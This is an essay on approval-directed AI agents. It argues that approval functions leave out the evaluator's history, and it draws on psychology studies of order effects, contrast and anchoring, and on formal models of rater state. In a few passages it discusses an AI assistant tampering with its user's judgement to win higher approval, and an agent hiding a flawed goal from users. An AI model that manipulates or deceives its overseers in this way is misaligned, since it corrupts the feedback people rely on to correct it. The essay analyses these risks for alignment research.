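# History dependence in human judgement and the definition of approval

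## What an approval function is and how history enters it

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, an approval function is a rule that assigns to each item the rating a specified person, the evaluator, would give it. An item is a single action, answer or pair of answers. Several proposals use an approval function in place of a written goal, so the system does whatever the evaluator would rate highest. The evaluator judges items one at a time, and their history at each item is everything they have seen, been asked and answered before it, in order.

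Psychologists have long known that history changes ratings. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) make the strong claim, in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, that people cannot use an absolute rating scale at all and rely on reference points from recent experience. An approval function whose only input is the item leaves out those reference points.

### The approval-directed agent

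Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the basic design in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In his example, an artificial agent, Arthur, estimates how a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh need not actually rate anything, so Arthur can decide in an instant by predicting what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought, and one person's predicted judgement can guide many agents at once.

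Christiano offered this as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. An agent with the wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem from its users, whereas he expected mistakes in an approval-directed design to be milder. If Hugh were apathetic and looked at proposals only superficially, Arthur would behave lackadaisically, and people would soon notice. The drawback is that Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so a chess-playing Arthur would not play a brilliant move that Hugh would think a blunder. The design depends mainly on Hugh's judgement, so it matters what exactly "the rating Hugh would give" refers to.

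Christiano illustrated the procedure with an imagined machine that answers questions in ordinary language. For each action *a*, the program asks the machine what Hugh would answer if he understood the current situation, were asked how good *a* is on a scale from 0 to 1, and had a few hours to decide. It then picks the action with the highest expected answer. The program therefore needs a function, V, that takes an action and returns a number. Christiano used that notation in a later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, where V(*a*) is the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection". He conceded there that defining V formally requires formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection".

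Neither phrase specifies the evaluator's history. "The operator" identifies a person but not a time, so Hugh is the operator on both Monday morning and Friday evening. "Upon reflection" gives him time to think but doesn't specify what he saw beforehand. Christiano recognised part of this problem. He worried that very long reflection, or the discovery that one is inside a thought experiment, might change a person's priorities, and he suggested falling back on "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". That excludes the outlandish cases, but it doesn't specify what Hugh read on the way to the desk or which other proposals he had judged that morning.

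One version of the design does index approval by time. When Arthur has to learn approval from examples, it models approval of action *a* separately for each step T, and Hugh may enter a value for any step whenever he likes. Arthur acts on a prediction of the value Hugh will enter, if he enters one. Christiano noted in passing that what Hugh does in the future depends on what Arthur does now. The action therefore influences Hugh before he judges it.

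Newer work keeps the simpler form. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a training method in which an agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. The reward depends only on the action and the situation *s*, which describes the agent's environment. The formula has no term for the overseer's condition.

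### One act, two ratings

Allen Parducci's *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968) is the standard example of what this omission can hide. People rated acts, including poisoning a neighbour's barking dog, from 1 to 10, where 10 meant extremely evil. *Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) reports that participants rated the poisoning as more evil after a mild wrong, such as stealing a hotel towel, than after a grave one, such as using guns on striking workers. Psychologists call this shift away from earlier items contrast, and a shift towards them assimilation.

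If Hugh were one of the participants, it would be unclear which of the two ratings was his approval, or here his disapproval, of poisoning the dog. Both are sincere answers from the same man to the same question about the same act, and V(*a*) doesn't specify which to use. Using the rating he would give if he had judged nothing earlier in the experiment only selects one history among many, because he would still have read about crimes and lived next to dogs. Averaging the two ratings also requires a choice, since somebody has to decide how much weight each one gets.

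A sceptic can reply that Hugh's opinion stayed the same and only his use of the numbers changed. After a run of petty thefts, he still has a 9 left to use. Vinson and colleagues acknowledge this criticism of Parducci and answer it with a 2009 experiment by Olivola and Sagara, whose participants chose between a riskier and a surer option with human lives at stake. Participants were more willing to take the risk if they had encountered many small disasters, and less willing if they had encountered many large ones. A choice between two options has no scale to reinterpret, so in that case at least, experience seems to have changed what people wanted. Parducci's raters may still have changed only how they used the numbers.

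For an approval-directed agent the reply is little comfort even if it is right, because Arthur maximises an *expected* rating and the sizes of the numbers count. Christiano's own illustration is a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapse, while Hugh, Arthur believes, knows whether it will hold. Some invented ratings show the trouble. Let a safe crossing earn 1, a crossing that ends in collapse earn 0, and waiting earn 0.991 in either case. The expected rating of crossing is

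0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.990,

and Arthur waits. Now let Hugh come to the question from a series of far worse catastrophes, so that he gives the collapse 0.2 instead of 0, with his other ratings unchanged. The expected rating of crossing becomes 0.992 and Arthur drives onto the bridge. Hugh may think exactly as badly of collapsing bridges as he did before. Had every rating moved up by the same amount, or stretched by the same factor, the choice would have stayed the same, but there is no reason to expect contrast to be so tidy.

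The evidence we have gives little reason to expect that thinking "at length", even for hours, would free Hugh from the influence of whatever he had just seen. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave hypothetical moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Order shifted the judgements of all the groups by similar amounts, and it also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Their *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015) found that a forced delay, with encouragement to consider other variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it, did not reduce the order effects. Other researchers have since confirmed that philosophers are subject to such effects, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post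 on Daily Nous, a site for academic philosophers. Hugh would have a few hours at a desk rather than a pause in the middle of an experiment, and longer or better-equipped reflection might do more, but anyone who relies on that needs to show it.

### History dependence and noise

The evaluator's state is whatever a history leaves in the evaluator that affects later answers, such as a memory, a mood, a standard of comparison or back pain. Carryover is the effect of an earlier item or answer on the answer to a later item. These terms cover several different things, which call for different remedies.

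An order effect is a difference in ratings that appears when the same items are shown in a different sequence. If Hugh reads a blunt answer and then a polite one, he may rate the blunt answer differently than if he had read the polite one first. The term describes this pattern without specifying its cause. Anchoring is a more specific effect, in which a particular value or example seen earlier pulls a later rating toward it. For example, after learning that a colleague gave an essay 9 out of 10, Hugh gives it 8 instead of the 6 he would otherwise have given. Fatigue depends mostly on how many answers Hugh has rated and very little on their content. By the two-hundredth answer, he skims and misses an error he would have caught at the tenth.

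Learning within a session can look the same from outside, because late ratings again differ from early ones, but the change may be an improvement. Halfway through a batch of medical answers, Hugh works out that a certain abbreviation refers to a dangerous dose, and from then on he marks down answers that use it. Drift is slow change in an evaluator's views or standards over days, months or years. Hugh cared little about privacy in January, but by December, after a year of news about leaks, he rejects actions he used to approve.

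Learning makes it hard to treat all history as contamination. Thinking about a question for a few hours changes a person's state, and the approval-directed design depends on that change. Christiano wanted overseers to grow wiser and better informed. In his words, "The overseer is not stable, but the overseer's values are." This assumes that learning can be cleanly separated from changes in values. When Hugh's judgements drift, it is often hard to tell whether he has learnt something about privacy or has come to value it more.

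Random noise is a separate matter. Write *x* for the item, *h* for the history and R for the rating. A fixed evaluator is one whose answer, or whose probability of each answer, depends on the present item alone:

P(R | *x*, *h*) = P(R | *x*) for every history *h*.

A fixed evaluator can still be noisy. Hugh might rate the poisoning 7 on some occasions and 8 on others, regardless of what he had judged before. Noise is the spread of ratings when the item and history both stay the same, whereas history dependence is a difference between the ratings *x* receives after one history and after another.

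This distinction matters in practice because averaging ratings reduces noise but may not remove the effect of history. If a hundred independent ratings of one item each have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, their mean has a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.1 points. If all hundred raters judged the towel theft first, and this added half a point to each rating, the mean would be half a point higher than if they had not judged the theft. Adding more raters with the same history would not reduce that difference.

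Telling the two apart requires looking at the order of the ratings. Vinson and colleagues did this with about 2.2 million business reviews from Yelp and more than four million film and television reviews from Amazon. They compared each rating with the average of the same reviewer's other ratings, then tested whether the gap depended on the reviewer's previous review. On Yelp, each additional star in the previous review went with a current rating about 0.16 or 0.17 of a star lower. For a review seven places back, the difference was only 0.02 or 0.03 of a star. The relationship vanished when they shuffled the reviews, as expected if it came from the sequence. The effect was small, accounting for around 2% of the variation in the Yelp ratings, and the method probably exaggerates it. The average used for comparison includes the previous review, so a one-star review lowers that average and makes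 the next rating look high by comparison even if nothing carried over. The shuffled comparison may not remove this problem.

Some apparent noise in judgements is also the effect of history that nobody recorded. If Hugh rates harshly because he slept badly, his ratings look random to anyone who does not know how he slept.

### Two ways to complete the definition

There are two main ways to try to repair V(*a*). One is to define approval over whole histories. The function then takes two inputs, the item and everything that came before it, so "poisoning the dog, after the towel" and "poisoning the dog, after the guns" can have different ratings without contradiction. This describes real people more faithfully, but it doesn't tell the agent which history's rating to use unless the definition adds a rule for choosing or combining histories. That rule matters a lot when the agent can affect what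 the evaluator sees. Christiano warned that a system trained on human ratings may learn to propose actions that distort a person's judgement merely by being viewed.

The other candidate is to define approval by one time-slice, the person as they are at one specified moment. Every question goes to Hugh as he was at, say, nine o'clock on a certain Tuesday, unaffected by earlier questions. This fixes the evaluator by stipulation. Christiano's loop over actions already seems to work this way, since each pass poses a fresh hypothetical that doesn't leave Hugh tired or primed for the next. HCH, an idealised tree of copies of one person who answer each other's questions, makes a similar assumption. Nobody can reset a living rater like this, so the ratings have to come from prediction or simulation, and someone has to choose which moment to use.

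If approval is defined over whole histories, an agent that can influence the evaluator's history may win approval by changing the evaluator instead of by acting well. Defining approval by the evaluator's judgement at a single moment prevents this, but everything the agent does is then permanently judged by a standard that reflects the evaluator's ignorance and passing moods at that moment.

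## How much of the past the function must record

If approval depends on whole histories, the function has a very large number of possible inputs. Suppose Hugh has judged ten items from a pool of 100, and items can repeat. He could have seen any of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, sequences, and a complete table of his approval needs an entry for each sequence paired with each item he might judge next. Most differences between these sequences probably don't affect his next answer. How much of the past the function can ignore depends on the evaluator, but we can specify exactly what it must record.

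### Three kinds of approval function

The simplest approval function, A(*x*), takes only the item and returns a rating, or a probability for each rating if the evaluator is noisy. For 100 items it needs 100 entries. It is correct only if the evaluator's way of judging doesn't change.

The function A(*h*, *x*) also takes the full history *h*, the list of every earlier item with the rating it received. It can describe any evaluator whose answers depend on that list in any way. But the function's values for different histories need not be related, so Hugh's ratings after one series of items imply nothing about his ratings after a series that nobody has shown him.

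Between these is A(*s*, *x*), where *s* is the evaluator's state. It comes with an update rule,

*s*′ = *u*(*s*, *x*, *r*),

which gives the new state *s*′ after the evaluator judges item *x* and answers *r*. The rule includes the rating because people react to their own answers as well as to what they were shown. If Hugh has just called an action an 8, he may feel he has to be consistent with that, and if his answers are partly random, a list of the items alone won't reveal that he said 8.

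The letter *s* can mislead here, because alignment papers such as *MONA* use it for the agent's environment. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, likewise write a person's approval of action *a* in situation *s* as δ(*s*, *a*). In the notation used here that is A(*x*), where the item *x* is an action in a situation. Yet their opening example is a digital assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy, which changes the evaluator.

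If the user counts as part of the environment, δ(*s*, *a*) becomes A(*s*, *x*). But the paper treats δ as the true feedback, and δ would then include any change the assistant had made to the user. That change could instead go in the paper's separate term for corrupted feedback. However, the main results assume that this term adds the same amount to the rating of every action in a given state, and contrast can raise one rating without changing another. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't fit this assumption.

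### The smallest sufficient state

Writing A(*s*, *x*) doesn't settle what the state *s* should contain. It must record enough of the past for the function to get every rating right, but if it records too much, the function becomes the table of all histories again. There is a standard way to find the smallest state that keeps all the information that affects the ratings.

Take two histories, *h* and *h*′. Count them as the same if the evaluator would respond to every possible future in the same way after either one. In symbols, for every series of items *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ of any length, and every series of ratings *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ,

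P(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *h*) = P(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *h*′).

This sorts all histories into classes, which are the states. The class determines the probabilities for the next rating, since that is the case *n* = 1.

The class also determines the next state. Suppose *h* and *h*′ are in the same class, and the evaluator now sees *x* and answers *r*. The probability of any later ratings, given that answer, is the probability of the whole series beginning with *r*, divided by the probability of *r*. Both probabilities are the same for *h* as for *h*′, so the two lengthened histories are also in the same class. That class depends only on the old class, the item and the rating, the only inputs *u* is allowed to use.

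A summary that merged histories from two different classes would get at least one probability wrong, because those histories give different probabilities for some future series. A summary that predicts everything can draw extra distinctions, but it can't have fewer states than there are classes.

Automata theorists call this idea Myhill–Nerode equivalence, after John Myhill and Anil Nerode, who worked on it in the 1950s. A machine that reads a binary number one digit at a time and reports whether it is divisible by three doesn't have to store the digits. If two numbers have the same remainder when divided by three, their remainders will still match after the same digits are added to the end of both, so there are three classes and the machine needs three states. The smallest machine for a task always has as many states as there are classes, and if there are infinitely many classes, no finite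 machine can do the task.

Physicists use a probabilistic version of this idea. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) group together the pasts of a random process that give the same probabilities for its future, and call each group a causal state. They proved, under some restrictions on the process, that the causal states store less information about the past than any other equally good predictor.

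A rater is a little different, because somebody else chooses the items. In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) extended the theory to channels, systems that turn a series of inputs into a series of outputs. A fixed evaluator corresponds to what they call a memoryless channel.

One of their examples, a channel that receives zeros and ones, shows how much less history an observer may need when past answers are also recorded. The channel normally passes each input through unchanged, but it flips the next input if it has received an odd number of ones since the last zero. An observer who has only the inputs may have to look back a very long way to find that zero. If the outputs are recorded too, the observer needs only the latest input and output. The count is now odd if both were 1, and even otherwise.

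In a variant, the channel outputs a random digit whenever the count is odd. The channel still has only two states, odd and even, but no fixed number of past inputs and outputs is always enough to determine which state it is in. A record of "the last ten items and ratings" is therefore not a safe substitute for the state, because it can contain far more information than the function requires and still leave the state undetermined.

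### Three artificial raters

Mozer, Link and Pashler (2011), in *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments*, describe an artificial rater whose impressions of six items are 8, 2, 4, 8, 6 and 4. An impression is the rating an item would get if nothing earlier interfered. The rater's actual ratings are 7, 3, 3, 9, 5 and 5. The table shows this "alternating" rater alongside two others, invented for comparison, that start from the same impressions.

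| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Alternating rater | 7 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Anchored rater | 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 6.25 | 6.13 | 5.06 |
| Comparing rater | 5.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.17 | 5.75 | 4.7 |

Subtracting the impressions from the alternating rater's ratings gives −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1. The error is always one point and its sign changes each time. If *m*(*x*) is the impression of item *x*, and *s* is either −1 or +1, the whole rater is

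A(*s*, *x*) = *m*(*x*) + *s*, with *s*′ = −*s*.

Its state is therefore one bit. The two items with an impression of 4 get a 3 and a 5, which looks like inconsistency until one knows the sign. (Working out the impressions when only the ratings are known is a harder problem, and a later section covers it.)

With 100 items to judge and 10²⁰ ten-item histories for each, the full table has 10²² entries. A computer filling in a billion entries every second would need more than 300,000 years to complete it. A table indexed by item and state has 100 × 2 = 200 entries and gives exactly the same ratings.

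The anchored rater moves halfway from its impression towards the last rating it gave:

A(*s*, *x*) = ½*m*(*x*) + ½*s*, with *s*′ = *r*.

The rater has no previous rating to move towards at first, so it rates the first item 8. It rates the second ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5, and so on. Every earlier item affects the latest rating, but the latest rating is enough to predict the next one, so the state is one number. If the rater reports only whole numbers from 1 to 10, and moves towards the number it reported, there are at most ten states and the table has at most 1,000 entries.

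The comparing rater judges each item against the mean impression of everything it has seen so far. Call that mean M. It gives the first item 5.5, the middle of the scale, and afterwards its rating is

5.5 + ½(*m*(*x*) − M).

The mean is enough to predict the next rating, so it is tempting to stop there. But suppose one copy of this rater has seen two items, with impressions 8 and 2, and another has seen that pair five times over. Both have a mean of 5, and both would rate a new item with an impression of 8 as 7. That item then raises the first copy's mean to 6 and the second's only to about 5.27. If the next impression is 4, the first copy's rating is 4.5 and the second's is about 4.86. The two histories agree about the next rating and disagree about the one after it, so they are different states. The rater needs the count *n* as well as the mean, and updates them by

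M′ = (*n*M + *m*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1), with *n*′ = *n* + 1.

After ten items with whole-number impressions from 1 to 10, the total lies between 10 and 100, so there are at most 91 possible means and 9,100 table entries for the eleventh judgement. The number of items has no limit, however, so no finite set of states covers sessions of every length.

"One number" and "two numbers" are slightly slippery measures of memory. A single number with enough digits can hold an entire history: give each of the 100 items a two-digit code and write the codes one after another behind a decimal point. Bits are safer. For a process that chooses its own outputs, computational mechanics measures the stored information as

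C = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the time the process spends in state *i*. A process with one state scores 0 bits, and one that alternates between two states scores 1, as the alternating rater's error does. The whole-number version of the anchored rater can store at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the comparing rater at most about 6.5 bits after ten items. A full list of the ten items takes about 66.

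The three raters also forget at very different speeds. Suppose two copies of one rater have different pasts but see the same items from now on. If they are anchored raters, the gap between them halves with each item, so a gap of 8 points falls below 0.01 after ten. Comparing raters forget more slowly. If the copies have each seen ten items, with means of 3 and 8, their next ratings differ by 2.5 points. The difference is still 1.25 after ten shared items and 0.25 after ninety. Alternating raters that start with opposite signs stay two points apart forever. Warm-up items would therefore bring an anchored rater almost exactly to a standard starting condition, but they wouldn't standardize an alternating rater.

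### Why a person's state is harder to pin down

An artificial rater of this sort changes only when it judges something. Anyone who knows how it started can work out its state from the transcript, the list of items and ratings. Hugh's state also changes between items. He sleeps badly, reads about a data leak, or talks to a colleague who thinks he has been too strict. The update rule needs another input, *z*, for everything of this kind,

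*s*′ = *u*(*s*, *x*, *r*, *z*),

and the transcript has no column for *z*.

Averaging over what the transcript leaves out can give a rating that Hugh would never give. Suppose he would rate some action 7 when rested and 4 after a bad night, and one night in three is bad. The mean is then 6. Recording more would help, but only with influences that somebody can identify and measure, such as hours of sleep. The effect of a conversation at lunch is hard to measure.

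The theory of causal states also assumes that the probabilities of different futures after a given past are the same whenever that past occurs. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024), on finding causal states from observations, states this condition, and Barnett and Crutchfield make the corresponding assumption for channels. Drift breaks the condition, because identical transcripts from January and December can then predict different ratings. Adding the date to the history fixes the definition in principle, but each date occurs only once, so nobody can gather repeated observations for it.

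Even within one afternoon, it is hard to test whether two histories leave Hugh in the same state. An experimenter would have to follow each history with the same items many times and compare how often Hugh gives each answer. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 50% chance of approval from a 60% chance takes nearly 400 runs of each history, and Hugh would have to start every run as he was before the first. A programmer can restore an artificial rater from a saved copy, but after one run Hugh has already judged the items and may well remember his answers.

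Barnett and Crutchfield note that if a system can't be restarted at will but is ergodic, one sufficiently long run can replace repeated runs, because it is representative of the system's behaviour in general. But a person who has judged a thousand actions doesn't go back to being someone who has judged none. Testing 400 different people once each avoids the memory problem, but it measures an average over 400 update rules, while the definition of approval refers to Hugh's.

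Researchers can propose a form for the state, fit an update rule to many people's behaviour, and check how well the result predicts other people's behaviour. This can show that a proposed state is too small, but it doesn't prove that any state is the smallest sufficient one.

### How much memory people use in a simple game

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) examines what information from earlier turns is needed to explain a player's next choice in a game. On each turn, the player chose one of four options and won between 1 and 100 points. The typical payout of each option drifted over time. The data came from 862 people, who completed 4,134 blocks of 150 turns, giving 617,871 valid turns. Players gave no ratings, but modelling ratings raises the same question of how much of the past to include.

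The usual answer in psychology is a running estimate for each option. After a player picks an option with estimated value Q and receives a reward *r*, the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward:

Q′ = Q + α(*r* − Q).

This works much like the anchored rater, with one number for each option. The researchers picked the best of many such models, which also included forgetting and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They then replaced its parts one at a time with neural networks, which can learn almost any rule from data. They fitted each model to data from 80% of the participants, used another 10% to choose settings such as network size, and tested it on the remaining 86 people. The score is the average (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the choice a player made. Random guessing scores 25%.

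The best conventional model scored 60.6%. When a neural network learned the update rule but still received only the chosen option's estimate and the latest reward, the score rose to 60.8%, which was not a significant improvement. So the conventional formula was about as good as any other rule restricted to the same information. A general-purpose recurrent network, which could retain any information about the past, scored 68.3%.

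When the update could use the estimates for all four options, the score rose to 65.4%. Adding separate memory variables, which influence how the model values a reward but don't directly determine which option it chooses, raised the score to 68.3%, level with the general-purpose network. More than half of the total gain therefore came from using the existing estimates together, and the rest came from storing other information.

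Given the same latest reward, players were more likely to stay with an option if its reward had risen than if it had fallen, as if they expected the trend to continue. The conventional model predicts the opposite because it keeps a running estimate for each option. If the latest reward is 60, the estimate is higher when the previous reward was 80 than when it was 40. In the fitted memory model, some combinations of the memory variables followed the last few rewards and others reflected the entire block. When the researchers gave the model different series of rewards followed by the same new reward, it valued that reward very differently depending on the series, and the difference could take several dozen turns to fade.

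These results don't show how many variables people need. The part of the winning model that handled rewards had 32 memory units, but that was the best of three sizes tried (16, 32 and 64), and the units may overlap in what they store. The experiment is better evidence against a small state than for any particular larger one. If a few running estimates are not enough for a game with four buttons, there is little reason to assume they would be enough for Hugh's opinions of an AI system's actions, though choosing buttons for points is very different from judging whether an action is good.

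Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers fitted one model to all the players, whose earlier choices reveal what sort of player they are. A model with more memory can use that information to tell cautious people from restless ones, which improves its predictions even if no individual remembers more than the conventional model assumes. Eckstein and colleagues ran further analyses and concluded that this could not account for their main results, but they accept that it may have contributed. The memory model also may not have captured everything that influenced players' choices, even though it predicted them as well as the general-purpose network did. Some of the remaining uncertainty may come from things the game never recorded, such as tiredness or distraction.

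## How earlier items change later judgements

Hugh rates an action in two steps. First he forms an impression of how good or bad it is. Then he turns that impression into a number by comparing the action with others he remembers and the ratings he gave them. If it seems slightly better than the last one, which got a 6, he gives it a 7. This action and its rating are then among those he compares the next action with. An earlier item can affect either step, by changing his impression of the present action or the number he picks for it.

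### What the person remembers

Psychologists disagree about what goes into the comparison. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, the person remembers the whole set of recent items. The rating is a compromise between where the item falls in the range of that set and where it ranks:

J = *w* × (*m* − min)/(max − min) + (1 − *w*) × (rank − 1)/(N − 1).

Here *m* is the impression, N is the number of items in the set, including the present one, and *w* is the weight on range, often about ½. J runs from 0 to 1 and is then stretched to fit the rating scale. Suppose Hugh's impression of an action is 5. If the set is 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, the action is halfway up the range and fourth lowest of five, so J is 0.625, or 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 10. If the set is 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9, the action is still halfway up the range but is now second lowest, so its rating falls to 4.4. This explains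 Parducci's finding that people judge a wrong more harshly among petty wrongs than among grave ones. But the order of the earlier items doesn't affect the result, so the formula can't explain why the most recent item should matter more than the others.

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, proposed a much smaller memory. They studied a task in which people hear or see one of a fixed set of stimuli, say ten tones, name its number and then learn the correct one. In their model the person has no lasting sense of how loud a "7" is. They remember the last item and its correct number, judge how different the new item is, and add that difference to the number. Remnants of earlier differences contaminate the new one. In a simplified form with one remnant, measured in steps of the scale, the rating is

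Rₙ = *m*ₙ + α(*m*ₙ₋₁ − *m*ₙ₋₂).

A single mechanism therefore shifts the rating towards the last item (assimilation) and away from the one before it (contrast). With α = 0.2, a 5 is rated 6 after a 3 and then an 8, but 4 after an 8 and then a 3.

Nobody tells Hugh the correct rating, so he would have to add the difference to his own last answer, and any mistake in it would pass undiminished to every later rating. DeCarlo and Cross (1990), in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*, avoid this by giving the person two reference points: the last item with its rating, and a long-term standard that stays put. If the last item gets weight φ, and *m* is now the rating the long-term standard alone would produce, then, without the logarithms of the original and without random error,

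Rₙ = φ(Rₙ₋₁ + *m*ₙ − *m*ₙ₋₁) + (1 − φ)*m*ₙ,

which rearranges to

Rₙ − *m*ₙ = φ(Rₙ₋₁ − *m*ₙ₋₁).

In an autoregressive model, each rating's error includes a fraction φ of the previous rating's error. If φ is 0.4, a rating that is one point too high adds 0.4 points to the next rating, 0.16 to the second, and about 0.06 to the third.

The same equation shows why studies can disagree about whether they have found assimilation or contrast. The rating rises with the previous *rating* and falls with the previous *item*, so two analysts can analyse the same data correctly and get different results. An analyst who compares people who gave the same previous rating will find contrast with the previous item. If the other leaves out the previous rating, they will find no effect of the previous item, because the two influences cancel on average.

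### Gaps between dots

Moral judgements are a poor test of these accounts because nobody knows the correct rating. In their 2010 paper, Mozer, Pashler and colleagues used a task with a correct answer. Participants saw two dots and rated the gap between them on a ten-point scale. There were ten gaps, so each had a correct rating. The researchers ran two experiments with 76 participants in each and controlled all 100 possible pairs of successive gaps. Otherwise, long gaps might have tended to follow long gaps, and a link between one gap and the next rating could have come from the order of the gaps instead of the participant.

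Earlier trials still changed the ratings, and the effects reached back two or three trials. This doesn't mean that participants remembered three gaps, because the last rating can carry traces of older ones, as it does for the anchored rater. The result is more of a problem for anyone who thinks that history matters only when values are unclear. Nobody's values change between one pair of dots and the next. (The researchers' main purpose was to remove these effects statistically, which a later section covers.)

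### Judges, loan officers and umpires

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Chen, Moskowitz and Shue looked for the same kind of dependence in the ordinary work of asylum judges, loan officers, and baseball umpires calling balls and strikes. In all three groups, a decision one way made the opposite decision more likely in the next case, for reasons unrelated to that case's merits.

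Chen and colleagues prefer to explain this by the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other one due. Their 2015 slides show a series of 21 coin flips as people tend to imagine it, in which neither side comes up more than twice in a row, and a real series that contains five heads in a row and later five tails. A judge who expects deserving and undeserving claims to alternate in this way will half expect to refuse the next claim after granting two.

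Chen and colleagues found quotas, learning and a wish to treat all parties fairly less consistent with the evidence than the gambler's fallacy, but they could not completely rule out contrast, in which a strong claim makes the next one look weak. The gambler's fallacy requires the judge to remember only past decisions, whereas contrast requires some memory of how strong the past claims were. Comparing cases that follow an overwhelming claim with cases that follow a barely successful one would help to distinguish the two explanations, since the judge granted the earlier claim in both situations. The answer determines whether the state in an approval function has to store earlier items, earlier ratings or both.

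The dependence was stronger among less experienced decision-makers and among moderate ones, who don't lean heavily towards either answer. It was also stronger after longer streaks, between successive cases that were similar or close together in time, and when incentives for accuracy were weak.

### Moral dilemmas

Philosophers who have spent years on a problem might be expected to hold steadier views of it. The 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was always Switch, in which flipping a switch diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack where it kills one person. The other was either Push, which means pushing a hiker into its path, or Drop, which means dropping someone into its path by pulling a lever. The scale ran from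 1, extremely morally good, to 7, extremely morally bad. The means for all participants were:

| Scenario | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People's judgement of each scenario moved towards their judgement of the one before it. This is assimilation, the opposite of what Parducci found with the poisoned dog. It probably happens because the two scenarios are so similar that people feel they should judge them the same way. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death finds it awkward to approve of killing a man by flipping a switch.

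Switch moved by a full point and Push by only 0.3. *Order effects in moral judgment* (*Philosophical Psychology*, 2012) describes a similar pattern. It argues that order affects judgements only of actions people normally find acceptable, and only directly after an action they find unacceptable. The shift in Push was small but statistically significant, which suggests that order can also affect judgements of actions people normally find unacceptable. Still, the asymmetry suggests that Hugh's approvals are less reliable than the condemnations.

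According to the objection in Section 1, people may keep the same opinion and only use the numbers differently. This objection is weaker here because the researchers also counted how many people gave both scenarios the same rating. The share was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. Stretching or shifting the scale wouldn't turn two different ratings into equal ones.

The 40% of philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion about these problems before the experiment showed order effects no smaller than anyone else's. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two scenarios the same was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. This was nominally a larger change than among other philosophers, though the researchers warn against reading much into comparisons of small subgroups. Telling people to reflect did not reduce the order effects,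 but the reflection was brief. Those told to reflect spent a median of 98 seconds on the first scenario, compared with 49 seconds for everyone else.

The evidence that order changes people's general principles is weaker. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Support was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, which did not differ significantly. The conditions closest to the original included too few philosophers for a proper comparison, so the earlier result may be right, but it needs another test.

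### Two questions in both orders

Pollsters have long known that the order of two questions can change the answers to both. In 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore. Half the sample heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. Among people with an opinion, 53% said yes about Clinton when he came first and 59% when he came after Gore. For Gore, the figures were 76% when he came first and 67% after Clinton.

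Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, predicted something that should stay the same even though both figures move. Call the questions A and B, and write P(A yes, B yes) for the probability of two yeses when A comes first and P(B yes, A yes) when B comes first. Their model requires

P(A yes, B yes) + P(A no, B no) = P(B yes, A yes) + P(B no, A no).

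The proportion of people who give matching answers doesn't depend on the order of the questions. When Clinton came first in the Clinton poll, 49% said yes to both and 29% said no to both, a total of 78%. When Gore came first, the figures were 56% and 21%, a total of 77%.

The model uses the mathematics of quantum theory but does not assume that the brain is a quantum computer. It represents a person's beliefs as an arrow, ψ, in a space of many dimensions. Each answer corresponds to a region of that space, and giving the answer projects the arrow onto it, much as a lamp casts a stick's shadow onto a wall. The probability of a series of answers is the squared length of the arrow after all the projections. Order matters because projecting onto the same two regions in the opposite order generally produces a different arrow.

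Let A and B stand for the projections for "yes" to each question, and I for leaving the arrow alone, so that I − A is the projection for "no" to A. With A first, the probability of matching answers is the average, in state ψ, of

ABA + (I − A)(I − B)(I − A).

Multiplying out the second term gives I − A − B + AB + BA − ABA. The ABA terms cancel and leave

I − A − B + AB + BA,

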